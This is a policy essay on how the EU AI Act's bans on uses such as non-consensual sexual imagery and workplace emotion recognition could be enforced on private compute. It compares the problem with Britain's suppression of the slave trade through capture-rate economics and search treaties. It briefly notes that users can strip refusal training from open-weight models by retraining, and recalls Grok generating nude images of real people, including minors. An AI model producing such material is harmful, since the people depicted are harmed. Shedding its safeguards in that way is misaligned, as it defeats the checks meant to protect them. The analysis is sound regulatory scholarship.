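# Enforcing Bans on Private AI Uses, with Lessons from the Suppression of the Slave Trade

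## Why a banned AI use on a private computer is hard to police

A ban on an AI use is a law against a particular use of artificial intelligence, such as making sexual images of a real person without consent, that leaves the underlying technology legal. The European Union now has nine such bans. People may break these bans on private compute, meaning computers that a person or organisation owns or rents and whose work no outsider can see.

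Governments faced a similar problem long before AI. Britain outlawed the Atlantic trade in enslaved Africans in 1807 and tried to stop it until the 1860s, joined slowly and often grudgingly by other states. The trade was profitable, ran under many flags, and mostly took place far from any court. Governments tried many methods against it, from treaty rights of inspection to cash rewards for naval crews, and the extensive records of the campaign offer some evidence on which methods work and under what conditions. The comparison is limited to enforcement methods and does not equate the wrongs.

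### Training, inference and weights

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Developers find the weights through training. They run examples through the model, measure how far each output is from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeat. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on thousands of AI chips (processors built for this arithmetic) in a data centre. Using the trained model is called inference, and each run takes far less computation than training. Somebody loads the weights and supplies a question or a photograph, and the computer produces a reply or a new picture.

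Most people only use AI models that run on somebody else's computers. They type into a website, and the company behind it holds the weights and does the computing. The company can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account, or replace the model overnight, and a regulator can make use of that control.

Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without the developer's involvement. Strong open-weight models at the end of 2026 include Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, and Large 4, a trillion-weight model from the Paris company Mistral. At one byte per weight, Large 4 would take up about a terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive, but running it at a useful speed takes several AI chips working together. Image generators are much smaller, and many run on a gaming computer's graphics card.

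A developer who regrets releasing an open-weight model can remove the file from its own website but can do little else. Copies that people have already downloaded keep working without an internet connection, and anyone who has one can make more identical copies. Recalling the model is harder than recalling cars with faulty brakes, because a car maker knows who bought the cars and the owners want the repair. The developer usually has no list of who has the model, and the people a regulator most wants to reach are the least likely to give it up.

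### The European Union's prohibited practices

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024, and its Article 5 contains the bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, which in slightly fuller words are:

1. manipulating or deceiving people, including by techniques they cannot consciously notice, so as to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm
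2. exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, to the same effect
3. social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did
4. predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
5. scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a facial recognition database
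6. inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
7. sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
8. identifying people at a distance and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions
9. generating intimate or sexually explicit material of a person without consent, or child sexual abuse material

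The first eight took effect in February 2025 and the ninth on 2 December 2026.

The ban covers three acts for every practice except the eighth, for which it prohibits only use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the three acts. Placing a system on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, whether as a download or through a website. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, which includes an organisation building a system for its own use. Use covers whatever happens afterwards. The Act calls whoever develops and supplies a system the "provider" and whoever uses one under their own authority the "deployer".

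Use is harder to police than supply. A seller has to let customers find the product, so selling it is more or less public, but people can use it in private.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, supplies the wording of the ninth ban. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so an accidental output does not count. For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person, which excludes cartoons. It also excludes edits, such as a new background, that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. Explicit consent makes the image lawful. Consent is irrelevant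 for child abuse material, but police work and the testing of systems for compliance can fall under a defence in national law.

So whether a picture of an adult breaks the law depends on whom it depicts, whether that person consented, and what the user intended. Even an inspector who could monitor the graphics card's calculations could not determine these facts from them.

Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines. According to the European Commission, the maximum is 35 million euros or, for a business, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that for small and medium-sized firms the maximum is the lower of the two figures. That makes a big difference to the sort of company likely to sell an undressing app. With an annual turnover of 2 million euros, it would risk a fine of at most 140,000 euros.

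National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans using a system the EU built for product safety, and anyone may send them a complaint. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any action a year after the first bans took effect.

On paper, the Act applies well beyond Europe. It covers providers anywhere in the world who put a system on the EU market. It also covers providers and deployers abroad if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

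### The exclusion for personal use

Article 2(10) exempts individuals who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity", a very large group, from the duties of deployers, and the definition of a deployer also excludes them. When the European Union added the ninth ban, it changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one. The new ban on use applies to deployers, so someone who makes such images at home and for nobody else seems, on a first reading, to fall outside it.

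The European Commission reads the exclusion more narrowly. It considers criminal activity never purely personal, even when no one profits from it. Other unlawful conduct, such as a breach of data protection law, can still be personal, in which case only those other laws apply. Whether the exclusion covers a home user therefore depends almost entirely on national criminal law. Making child sexual abuse material is generally a crime in EU countries, so the person who makes it loses the exclusion. Someone who makes a sexual image of an adult and never shows it to anyone loses the exclusion only if national law punishes making such images, not just sharing them.

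This is provisional, because the guidelines do not bind the courts. They were published 22 months before the ninth ban began to apply, and Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that they do not cover it. It is sensible to infer that their reasoning extends to the ninth ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The exclusion applies only to the user. A firm that sells to hobbyists still has all the duties of a provider, and a free and open-source licence does not exempt a system that falls under Article 5.

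A ban is harder to enforce when people run open-weight models at home. In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the European Union suggests safeguards that a provider might adopt: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Only the first two affect the model's weights. The rest operate outside the model, typically on the provider's servers, so a person who runs the weights at home can do without them. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but the user can weaken it with a little further training.

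If a system has a lawful main purpose, its provider is responsible only for outcomes that a user can get without "significant technical modification". Suppose a developer releases an image model with decent safeguards and a user removes them by retraining. If that retraining counts as significant (nobody has yet tested how much is enough), the developer has probably complied. The user is at home and acting for private reasons. Where national criminal law does not punish what the user did, nobody may have broken Article 5, even though the person in the picture is harmed just the same.

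### Four cases

How hard a ban is to police depends heavily on who runs the computer and how many other people have to know about the banned use. Four cases show the range.

In the easiest case, a firm sells a tool for making sexual images of real people. Almost anyone can see the offer, because the firm has to advertise, take payments and keep a website or a place in an app store, and an investigator can buy a subscription. Individual images are harder to see, since they pass only between the customer and the firm's server. The harm falls on the people in the pictures, mostly women, many of whom will learn of it only if an image circulates. The business leaves many traces in payment records, hosting contracts and customer accounts. Governments can also know which company to contact when the tool is a general-purpose service, as they did when users of Grok, the AI assistant on the platform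 X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) recalls the international outcry over those images earlier in the year.

An employer who uses emotion recognition on staff is harder to detect. For example, software might score call-centre workers for irritation in their voices. Managers and the technical department can see it, but the vendor may not know. The workers are harmed when a supervisor judges them on the score. Unlike most victims of a hidden AI use, they are in the building and can complain if they find out. The software also leaves ordinary office records, such as a purchase contract, stored recordings and odd remarks in personnel files. The ban binds the employer even if the vendor's terms of use also forbid this use. The exception for medical and safety reasons complicates the case,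 because identical software can be lawful in one workplace and unlawful in another.

The third case is an organisation that rents chips in a data centre abroad to run a model its home state has banned. This case is partly hypothetical, because Article 5 bans practices rather than models. In a similar case that present law does cover, a European company computes social scores on machines rented overseas and acts on the scores at home. That breaks the Act wherever the machines are. The data-centre operator knows who pays, how many chips the customer has and how much power they draw, but does not ordinarily look at what the chips are doing. The home regulator knows less and has no right to enter the data centre. The host government could send an inspector if it had a relevant law and a reason to enforce it. Who is harmed depends on the model, and the harm may be spread so thinly over the public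 that no particular person has a complaint to make. The organisation leaves invoices and network records, but most of them are abroad.

A banned use is hardest to police when one person runs a downloaded model at home. Suppose he makes sexual pictures of a neighbour. Nobody else can see him do it, and the neighbour, who is the victim, may never know. He will leave image files on a disk, which he can erase, and perhaps a download record at the site that hosted the model weights. His electricity bill will look like that of someone who plays video games. If the police ever learn of the pictures, it will probably be because he showed them to somebody or because officers seized the computer over something else.

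### The suppression of the slave trade, 1807 to the 1860s

According to *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez, 2008), British ships carried more than half of the transatlantic slave trade in the years just before Parliament banned it, and an estimated 609,000 enslaved people reached the Americas in the first decade of the nineteenth century. A ship at sea is governed by the law of its flag state, the country whose flag it flies. The British ban therefore applied only to British ships, and much of what followed was an effort to stop the trade on ships flying other flags.

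| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1807 | Britain forbids its subjects to trade in slaves, on pain of losing the ship and paying £100 for each captive. The United States passes its own ban, which takes effect in 1808. |
| 1808 | The Royal Navy sends a first patrol of two vessels to West Africa. |
| 1811 | Parliament makes slave trading a serious crime, with up to 14 years' exile to a penal colony. |
| 1817–18 | Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands sign treaties that grant a right of search, so that British warships may stop and search their merchant ships. The treaties also create mixed courts, in which judges from both countries decide whether a captured ship was a slaver. In December 1817 a British judge rules that the navy may not search foreign ships without such a treaty. |
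| 1820 | The United States declares slave trading to be piracy and punishable by death. Spain's own ban takes effect. |
| 1826 | Brazil agrees by treaty to outlaw the import of slaves within a few years. Imports carry on regardless. |
| 1835 | Spain accepts an equipment clause. A court may now condemn a Spanish ship, that is, declare it forfeit, for carrying slaving gear such as shackles, with no captives aboard. |
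| 1839 | Portugal refuses a stronger treaty, and Parliament authorises British courts to condemn Portuguese slave ships anyway. Portugal signs in 1842. |
| 1842 | The United States agrees to keep a squadron of its own off Africa but still refuses a right of search. |
| 1845 | Brazil lets its treaty lapse. A British act, the Aberdeen Act, sends Brazilian slave ships before British courts. |
| 1850 | With British warships operating in its waters, Brazil passes a new law against the trade and this time enforces it. The traffic ends within about three years. |
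| 1862 | The United States, in the middle of its civil war, grants Britain a right of search by treaty and accepts mixed courts. |

By the late 1860s only a few hundred captives a year were crossing the Atlantic, but Martinez cites an estimate that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income in an average year between 1807 and 1867. In the 1840s, between a sixth and a quarter of the navy's ships took part. Few governments would commit resources on that scale to stop emotion recognition in offices.

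It is also hard to tell which of the measures ended the trade. In her account, it finally stopped only when attitudes changed in the countries concerned and their governments enforced their own laws. Foreign pressure seems to have helped change those attitudes, but she finds it difficult to separate the effect of the courts from other influences. She concludes that neither naval force nor international law would have been enough alone. Anyone who argues that one measure from the table, such as the equipment clause, would work by itself on AI needs to address this problem first.

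### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Banned AI use on a private computer is hard to police for some of the same reasons the slave trade was. The forbidden act brings in money, or at least something the user badly wants. Everyone involved in the deal is willing. The trader in Africa, the ship's captain and the planter in Cuba all wanted the voyage to succeed, just as the seller of an undressing app and its customer both want the picture. The people harmed cannot report the crime as a victim of theft would. The captives in a ship's hold had no one to go to, and a woman whose neighbour has made pictures of her does not know they exist. Violators can also choose among jurisdictions. A slave trader could buy papers for another flag, and an organisation with a banned model can rent chips in another country in an afternoon.

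The comparison with the slave trade fits some of the four cases better than others. Staff subjected to emotion recognition are victims who can complain, so theirs is more like an ordinary labour law case than the slave trade. A home user may have no commercial motive, in which case a regulator has no payments to trace.

A banned AI use is also physically harder to detect than a slave ship was. The ship was large and slow, spent weeks at sea, and had to call at known stretches of coast, and a lookout could spot it from miles away. Under the early treaties, only the captives themselves counted as evidence, which is why some crews hurried them ashore or threw them overboard when a cruiser came into view. A computer can make a forbidden image in seconds, with no sign visible from the street, and the user may delete the image by evening.

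A slaving voyage also needed a crew, investors, suppliers and officials willing to ignore it, so dozens of people knew about it and any of them might talk. Someone using a banned AI at home can do it alone. When a court condemned a slave ship, the owner had to find the money for another. A court order to delete a model's weights removes only one copy of a file that other people still have.

Data centres fall somewhere in between. The large ones are bigger than any ship, use as much electricity as a town, and cannot be moved, although the work inside them can be shifted to another building. A firm that runs a model for customers can also log the time of every request and the account that made it, whereas a naval officer in 1840 had to work from false papers and whatever he found below deck. These logs help enforcement only as long as someone other than the violator holds them.

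## How often violators must be caught for a ban to deter

Regulators will not find every banned use of AI, just as navies did not find every slave ship. A ban can still deter violations if enforcers catch violators often enough to make violations unprofitable. The catch rate needed depends on how much violators spend, how much they earn if they escape, and how much they lose if caught. A fair number of these figures survive for the slave trade.

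### The break-even capture rate

Take a trader who spends C on a voyage. If he gets through, he sells his cargo for R. With probability p the navy captures him, and then he earns nothing and also pays a penalty F, such as a fine. He has spent C either way, so his expected profit is

(1 − p)R − C − pF

This is zero when R − C = p(R + F), which gives the break-even capture rate:

p = (R − C) / (R + F)

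If the navy captures a larger share of ships than this, the average voyage loses money.

Suppose R is five times C and the law imposes no penalty beyond the loss of ship and cargo. The break-even capture rate is then 4C/5C, or 80%. If the navy catches only 20% of voyages, the trader's expected profit is 0.8 × 5C − C = 3C. He would pay an added fine only one time in five, so the fine would have to be 15C to cancel that profit. Few people can pay fifteen times what they have just invested, and raising a fine beyond what a person owns does not deter him further.

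The formula assumes a trader who cares only about the average result, knows the true value of p, and has no more profitable use for his money. It also treats R as fixed, but enforcement raises R, which makes deterrence harder. When the navy takes ships out of the trade, fewer captives reach the market, buyers bid up the price, and R rises for every trader who gets through. If R rises from 5C to 10C, the break-even rate rises from 80% to 90%.

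Even on this simple model, raising the chance of capture cuts expected profit more than raising the fine by the same proportion, because capture also takes away the revenue. A 10% increase in p cuts expected profit by 0.1p(R + F), while a 10% increase in F cuts it by only 0.1pF. Criminologists have mostly found that the likelihood of capture deters people more than the severity of the punishment does, and that making long sentences longer adds little. Offenders often don't know what the penalty is, and it would come only later. But much of that research concerns ordinary street crime, and a Havana merchant who kept accounts was probably closer than a burglar to the calculating trader the model assumes.

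### What a slaving voyage cost and earned

Politicians liked to quote the mark-up on a captive. Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the official record of a debate in March 1850, shows the prime minister, Lord John Russell, citing a cargo of people who cost 5,000 dollars on the African coast and sold for 25,000 in Brazil. He called this a 500% profit, but it is 400%, before paying for the ship, crew and food. In the same debate Henry Labouchere, the trade minister, put the price of an adult man at about £20 in Africa and £100 in Cuba. HistoryNet gives a wider gap for the mid-1800s, when a captive bought for about 40 dollars' worth of goods sold for between 400 and 1,200 dollars.

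Robert Shufeldt, a former American naval officer then commanding merchant ships between New York and Havana, gave a fuller account of the costs in a letter to a friend in January 1861, published by Drake in *Secret History of the Slave Trade to Cuba*. The outlay in his example is 63,500 dollars: 7,000 for the ship, 37,500 for 750 captives at 50 dollars each, and 19,000 for the captain and crew. He expected at least a third of the captives to die at sea. The 500 survivors sell for 800 dollars each, or 400,000 dollars, of which 100,000 goes on bribes. The remaining 300,000 dollars is about 4.7 times the outlay, so the break-even capture rate is 79%.

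Shufeldt knew slaving captains, but this is a typical voyage as he understood it, not the accounts of a real one. It has no separate line for food, for example. The surviving accounts of 17 illegal expeditions show much lower profits. Successful ones made a profit of close to 100% in less than a year, so R was only about twice C.

| Basis of the figures | R as a multiple of C | Break-even capture rate with no extra penalty | Extra penalty needed if the navy catches 20% |
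|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's cargo, purchase price only | 5 | 80% | 15C |
| Shufeldt's example | 4.7 | 79% | 14C |
| Accounts of 17 expeditions | 2 | 50% | 3C |

The account books deserve the most weight, and they suggest that enforcement was much easier than the speeches implied, though still hard. Threatening the loss of the ship was also a weak deterrent. The ship was only a ninth of the outlay in Shufeldt's example, and once the captives were ashore, the crew pulled a plug from the hull and sank it to destroy the evidence.

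### How many ships the navy caught

Martinez compared court outcomes with a database of known slaving voyages. On average, 18.8% of the known voyages between 1830 and 1845 ended in the mixed courts. The share was highest in 1835, when 39% of departing ships ended up there.

Martinez warns that these percentages are probably too high, because the database drew partly on court records and so is more likely to include captured ships than successful smugglers, who might leave no record. The database covers a little over 80% of the voyages historians think took place over the whole history of the trade, and a larger share for the later years. If a fifth of voyages were missing and all of them got through, the 18.8% would drop to about 15%. Her percentages also err in the other direction, because they leave out ships that Britain tried in its own courts, which took over much of the work after 1839.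 The historian David Eltis counted both kinds of court and arrived at one ship in five. Martinez also cites an estimate of one in four.

William Gladstone, the future prime minister, gave the Commons much lower capture rates in 1850. They came from Foreign Office returns and ranged from about 4% to 13% a year between 1840 and 1847. He didn't say what they were percentages of. If the returns counted captives rather than ships, that would explain much of the gap, because a ship seized before loading adds nothing to a count of captives.

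A capture rate of one in five is well below every break-even rate in the table. Even at 39%, with R only twice C, the average voyage would have made a profit of 22% on the outlay. The navy caught more ships than a sceptic might expect, but far too few to make the trade unprofitable.

A capture rate below break-even still has some effect, because it works like a tax. If competition has already eliminated profits, traders who lose one ship in five must charge 25% more to cover their losses, and planters buy fewer people at the higher price. Gladstone conceded this, but he put the tax at 10% or 15% at the very most and objected that the fleet had not been sent to Africa to collect a tax.

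Capture rates also varied widely by place. Captain Edward Butterfield, who commanded three of the squadron's fastest ships at various times, took forty vessels between 1840 and 1842. Portuguese merchants told him that he had caught at least 60% of the slavers trying to leave his stretch of coast. The captives on the last ship he took had spent fourteen months in a holding pen because no ship could get out. He also boarded a lawful merchant vessel on which slave traders who had given up the business as unprofitable were returning to Rio with their families. This is Butterfield's account of his own success, and part of it is second-hand. But 60% is above the 50% implied by the account books, and traders did quit, which is consistent with the formula. They could also move to another part of the coast. Commodore Charles Hotham, who later commanded the squadron, said this happened whenever the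 navy closed one place.

### Spreading the loss over many voyages

A merchant with everything he owns in one ship might stay at home even when the odds are in his favour, because the navy has a one in five chance of ruining him. This risk should have made the trade easier to deter than the formula implies, but traders reduced it by sharing voyages.

Suppose the merchant buys a tenth of each of ten voyages instead of the whole of one. The navy still catches one ship in five and a successful voyage still doubles the money, so his expected profit is the same. But he now loses money only if the navy takes at least six of the ten ships. If the captures are independent, the chance of that is about 0.6%, down from 20% with a single voyage. With so little risk of a loss, a cautious investor can behave like the trader in the formula, who looks only at the average.

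Shufeldt described a Havana company with a million dollars in capital that brought in nine-tenths of the captives reaching Cuba. It bought ships that were "not too large, or too expensive" to spread its money over more of them. He thought that putting more warships around Cuba had only increased the number of slavers. In the trade's last years, from 1850 to 1866, investors in the United States, Cuba, Africa, Spain and Portugal jointly financed voyages, and merchants and bankers helped hide the money among ordinary commercial payments.

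Pooling works less well if captures come in clusters. A captain like Butterfield, who shut a whole stretch of coast, could take several of a company's ships in one season.

Traders could also buy insurance, which swaps an uncertain loss for a certain cost that is slightly larger on average. An insurer who expects to lose one ship in five has to charge at least a fifth of the insured value, plus a margin. In 1839, when he was colonial secretary, Russell complained that companies were selling slave-trade insurance on a large scale. Martinez found testimony that heavier patrolling raised premiums and at times made cover impossible to get. Some underwriters also excluded ships seized under the anti-slavery treaties, which put that risk back on the traders, though those with enough partners could carry it themselves. This is decent evidence that the patrols worried insurers, whose business was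 estimating p.

### What the campaign cost

Policing was a small part of what it cost Britain to suppress the slave trade, so the total is a misleading guide to what policing costs. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) puts the total at 1.78% of national income a year between 1808 and 1867, of which naval, legal and diplomatic work accounts for only 0.05%. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up or lost. Leaving the slave trade, including the sale of goods to slave traders, cost 0.55%, and lower exports to the British West Indies cost 0.54%. Higher sugar prices cost consumers another 0.24%. (The listed items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%, but policing is a small share of either total.) The paper also reports about 5,000 British deaths, mainly from disease.

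So obeying the ban cost Britain far more than enforcing it on others. That is mildly encouraging for AI, since a country that gives up undressing apps loses very little. Enforcement was still expensive. William Hutt, the MP who led the opposition to the patrols, put the cost at £700,000 a year in 1850. The government answered that ten or twelve of the 26 ships off West Africa would have to stay anyway to protect lawful trade.

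Critics also calculated a cost per captive. In June 1868 Colonel Sykes, another MP, added up five years of bounties, crew pay, court costs and support for freed people to get £670,930. He divided this by the 1,404 captives taken off West Africa between 1863 and 1867, which gave nearly £478 each. According to Hansard, the Treasury's spokesman admitted that the returns Sykes had used were apt to mislead. Most of the captures in those years had been off East Africa. Using the Treasury's total of 3,906 captives for both coasts, the cost falls to about £172 each. That figure is too low, because Sykes had left out crew pay for the East African ships.

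Even with better accounts, the method would have been misleading, because a patrol's cost per capture rises as it deters more slavers. The navy took 1,395 of Sykes's 1,404 captives in 1863 and only nine in the next four years. Suppose a patrol costs £100,000 a year. If a hundred slavers sail and it catches twenty, each capture costs £5,000. If the patrol then deters all but five and catches one of those, the cost per capture is £100,000. If it deters all of them, there are no captures and the cost per capture is undefined.

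The sensible measure is the cost per voyage prevented, which requires an estimate of how many ships would have sailed without the patrol. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, made a similar estimate when he reckoned that ships captured empty over ten years might otherwise have carried 190,000 people. Martinez counts at least 225 ships that the mixed courts condemned empty, which at 400 captives each would be 90,000 people, but she points out that many of those people may have been carried across on other ships.

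Few captures can also mean that the trade ended for another reason, or that smugglers got better at hiding. Similarly, no enforcement action was announced in the first year of the EU's AI bans, which is equally consistent with everyone obeying the bans and with the bans being completely ignored.

### The dispute in Parliament, 1848–50

By the late 1840s many people in Britain thought the patrols had failed. According to Hansard, Hutt argued in 1848 that the trade was larger than before the navy tried to stop it. He then chaired two Commons committees on the question. The second, in 1849, adopted his report against the patrols by his own casting vote. A House of Lords committee reached the opposite conclusion. In March 1850 Hutt asked the Commons to seek release from the treaties that obliged Britain to keep warships off Africa.

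His main charge was that the squadron was futile. Exports of captives fell to about 30,000 in 1842 but climbed back to 84,000 by 1847, while the squadron was getting stronger. He attributed the drop to a commercial depression and to officials in Cuba and Brazil who briefly tried to stop imports. Hotham had told the committee that the trade depended entirely on demand and had little or nothing to do with the squadron.

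The patrols raised the price of slaves in Cuba by less than supporters such as Labouchere claimed. Using what shippers charged to carry free labourers, he estimated that without any enforcement a man bought for £20 in Africa would cost £26 10s. delivered to Cuba. The actual price was about £100, and he credited the squadron with the difference. But losing one ship in five to the navy would raise the £26 10s. only to about £33. Much of the remainder probably went on deaths at sea, profit and bribes. In Shufeldt's later example, bribes alone come to 200 dollars, or about £40, for each person landed.

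Gladstone replied with prices from the purchase book of a Brazilian estate. The price of a captive rose from 300–350 milreis (the Brazilian currency) in 1828 to 700–800 in 1844, then fell to 400–450 by 1847, even though the navy had added ships in the meantime. This weakens the claim that the patrols set the price, but it doesn't show that they had no effect, because nobody knows what the price would have been without them.

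The other charge was cruelty, which Gladstone said decided his vote. Slavers had turned to small, fast ships and packed them tightly. By his count, they now carried nearly eight captives for every two tons of shipping, compared with three captives sixty years earlier. The navy treated extra water casks as proof that a ship was a slaver, so captains sailed without them, and one witness who knew the trade said captives died of thirst. Gladstone assumed that the death rate at sea had risen by ten percentage points, which meant 8,000 to 9,000 more deaths a year, while the navy freed 5,000 or 6,000 people.

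His opponents disputed the death rates. One speaker said that at least 14% of captives had died on the crossing when the trade was legal and regulated, compared with 9.5% by then on ships the navy captured and 5% on ships that escaped. Gladstone thought 10% was the most anyone could claim for the legal trade, and he cited estimates of 24% and 33% for his own day. Depending on whose figures were right, the patrols either killed thousands of people a year or made the crossing safer. His opponents also argued that, whatever the death rates, many more people would make the crossing if the patrols stopped, and that planters would take less trouble to keep captives alive as they became cheaper. Hotham, whom both sides quoted constantly, thought that the blockade was futile and that withdrawing it with nothing in its place would make the trade crueller.

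The Commons rejected Hutt's motion by 232 votes to 154, but the result does not show how members judged the evidence. The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained that Russell had made it a vote of confidence in his government, so members were not voting on the merits. The paper was hardly neutral, since it admired the speeches on the losing side, but a government's supporters do vote differently when its survival is at stake. Within months Brazil passed and enforced its own law against the slave trade, so nobody found out what the patrols would have achieved alone.

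### Putting AI into the formula

The formula has to change before it fits AI, because capture takes less away. A captured slaver lost nearly everything he had put into the voyage. When a cloud company closes a customer's account, the customer usually still has a copy of the weights. If a share s of the outlay survives capture, the break-even rate becomes

p = (R − C) / (R + F − sC)

If R is five times C and there is no penalty, the capture rate needed to deter is 80% when none of the outlay survives capture and 98% when nine-tenths of it does. If the whole outlay survives, the rate is 100%, because a violator who loses only the revenue from one attempt will try again unless capture is certain or there is a real penalty.

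A violator can also keep its revenue after being caught. The navy seized captives before the trader could sell them, but a regulator usually arrives after the customers have paid. Expected profit is then R − C − pF, and the break-even rate is (R − C)/F. The firm that sells sexual images of real people has a turnover of 2 million euros, so its maximum fine is 140,000. Suppose it spends 800,000 a year, mostly on advertising and computing (an invented figure, like the others below), which leaves a profit of 1.2 million before any fine. If the regulator catches it every year and imposes the maximum fine, it still keeps 1.06 million, so on these numbers no capture rate deters it. If the authorities could also take the year's revenue, the original formula would apply again and the break-even rate would be 56%. For a firm like this, confiscating the revenue or closing the business matters much more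 than the fine.

The result is the opposite for an employer using emotion recognition. Say the software costs 50,000 euros a year and saves 200,000, and the company is too big for the small-firm cap. With the maximum fine of 35 million, a capture rate of under half a percent would be enough to deter it. A more plausible fine of 1 million would require 15%. Either rate looks achievable when staff can complain. But the formula assumes employers know their odds of being caught, and with no record of fines they have little basis for estimating them. It is also unclear whether the software saves any money.

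The organisation that rents chips abroad looks most like a slave trader. Its spending can be large, and it can divide the work among several data centres, much as the Havana company divided its capital among ships. If one operator throws it out, it loses its prepaid rent and any unsaved work. Its gain from the banned model may be impossible to express in money, particularly if the organisation is part of a government.

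The person at home spends almost nothing, because he already owns the graphics card. He earns nothing either, so R is whatever the pictures are worth to him. With C at zero, the penalty has to be R(1 − p)/p, even if he loses the pictures when he is caught. If the police catch one such user in a thousand, the penalty has to be 999 times R, or about 50,000 euros for a man who values the pictures at 50 euros. A legislature could write that into law, but deterrence would then depend entirely on the size of the penalty, with only a tiny chance of capture, and criminologists trust that combination least.

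The capture rate is unknown in all four cases, and it will be harder to reconstruct than it was for the slave trade. Historians can estimate how many slavers escaped because ships left traces in ports on both sides of the Atlantic. A picture that someone makes at home and deletes leaves no such trace, so even a complete list of prosecutions would not show what share of users the police had caught. Many people would also never calculate whether breaking the ban was worth the risk. Some will avoid such tools simply because the law forbids them, and others because they fear a neighbour finding out. That fear also belongs in F and may be the largest part of it.

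## How states gain the right to inspect ships and data centres

A navy can catch slavers only if it has the legal right to board their ships. During its war with Napoleon, Britain claimed a belligerent's right to stop foreign ships and used it against slavers too. That right ended with the war, and from 1817 Britain had to negotiate permission by treaty with each flag state separately. Anyone drafting rules for inspecting foreign data centres faces much the same questions as those negotiators: who may enter, on what grounds, who rules on the findings, and who pays if the inspector was wrong.

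### A search at sea, step by step

Britain's negotiators worked from a template. Its 1841 treaty with Ecuador, which *Legislation on the slave trade* reprints, and the 1862 *Treaty between United States and Great Britain* have nearly identical wording on searches and courts. Under the 1862 version, a search went like this:

1. Each government chose which of its warships would take part, gave them special written instructions, and told the other government the ships' names, their strength and who commanded them. No other ship could search.
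2. The warship had to meet the merchant ship in the right waters, either within 200 miles of the African coast (and south of the 32nd parallel north) or within 30 leagues, about 90 nautical miles, of Cuba. It could not search in the other country's ports or territorial waters, and it could never search a naval ship.
3. The commander needed "reasonable grounds" to suspect that the ship was trading in slaves, had done so earlier in the voyage, or had fitted out to do so.
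4. The officer who went aboard normally had to be a lieutenant or above. He showed the ship's master his instructions and handed over a signed certificate giving his rank, his ship and the sole purpose of the search, which was to look for slave trading.
5. If the papers were in order and the business lawful, he recorded the search in the ship's log and let it go.
6. If he found evidence, he could detain the ship. He wrote a signed declaration of the state in which he had found it, with the latitude and longitude, and gave the master a list of the papers on board and a certificate of the number of captives. The master and a few of his crew had to stay aboard, and the court later questioned them.
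7. A crew from the warship sailed the captured ship to a mixed court, in Sierra Leone or at the Cape of Good Hope for captures off Africa and in New York for captures off Cuba.

The Ecuador treaty's search rules had none of the limits on waters, so the American signature bought a narrower right.

The two governments each appointed a judge and an arbitrator to every court. The judges read the ship's papers, took statements from the master and other leading people on board, and were supposed to rule within 20 days, or two months at most. If they disagreed, they chose one of the two arbitrators by lot to cast a third vote. Nobody could appeal the ruling. The court ruled only on the ship, its cargo and the captives, and the crew went home for trial under their own country's law.

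If the court released the ship, its owner could claim damages, which the captor's government had to pay within a year. The claim could include missed freight income, the value of the ship and cargo if they were lost, 5% interest, and a fixed allowance for each day of delay, from £5 for a ship of 100 tons to £15 for one of 300. The owner got nothing for the detention if both judges agreed that the master's fault had misled the captor, or if the ship was carrying slaving equipment. An officer who wilfully broke the rules also faced punishment by his government.

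### How an unlawful search could free a slaver

All this procedure protected shipowners and flag states, but the captives also depended on it, because the court could free them only if the capture had been lawful. Haslam's *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition* follows four cases at Sierra Leone in which a ship had traded illegally and the navy had also captured it illegally. The problem arose from the 1817 treaty with Portugal, which let British officers search Portuguese ships on either side of the equator but detain them only north of it, because Portugal still allowed part of the trade to the south.

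In December 1822 HMS Bann seized the *Sinceridade* with 123 captives aboard. The ship had no royal passport for slave trading and had loaded its captives outside the area Portugal allowed, but the Bann had captured it about eight miles south of the equator, so the court ordered it returned to its owners. At least half of the captives were so ill that they were already ashore, and the British arbitrator, Fitzgerald, persuaded the parties not to send any of them back. The parties left the two governments to decide whether the owners should be compensated for the captives.

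HMS *Atholl* captured the *Activo* south of the equator in February 1826, with 163 captives aboard. Six of them gave evidence establishing that the traders had bought all the captives north of the equator. While they waited in harbour, short of provisions and afraid that the court would not free them, the captives rose against their guards and escaped to the shore. The court still ordered their return. The acting governor refused to hand them over, although the government's lawyers in London later advised that they should have gone back.

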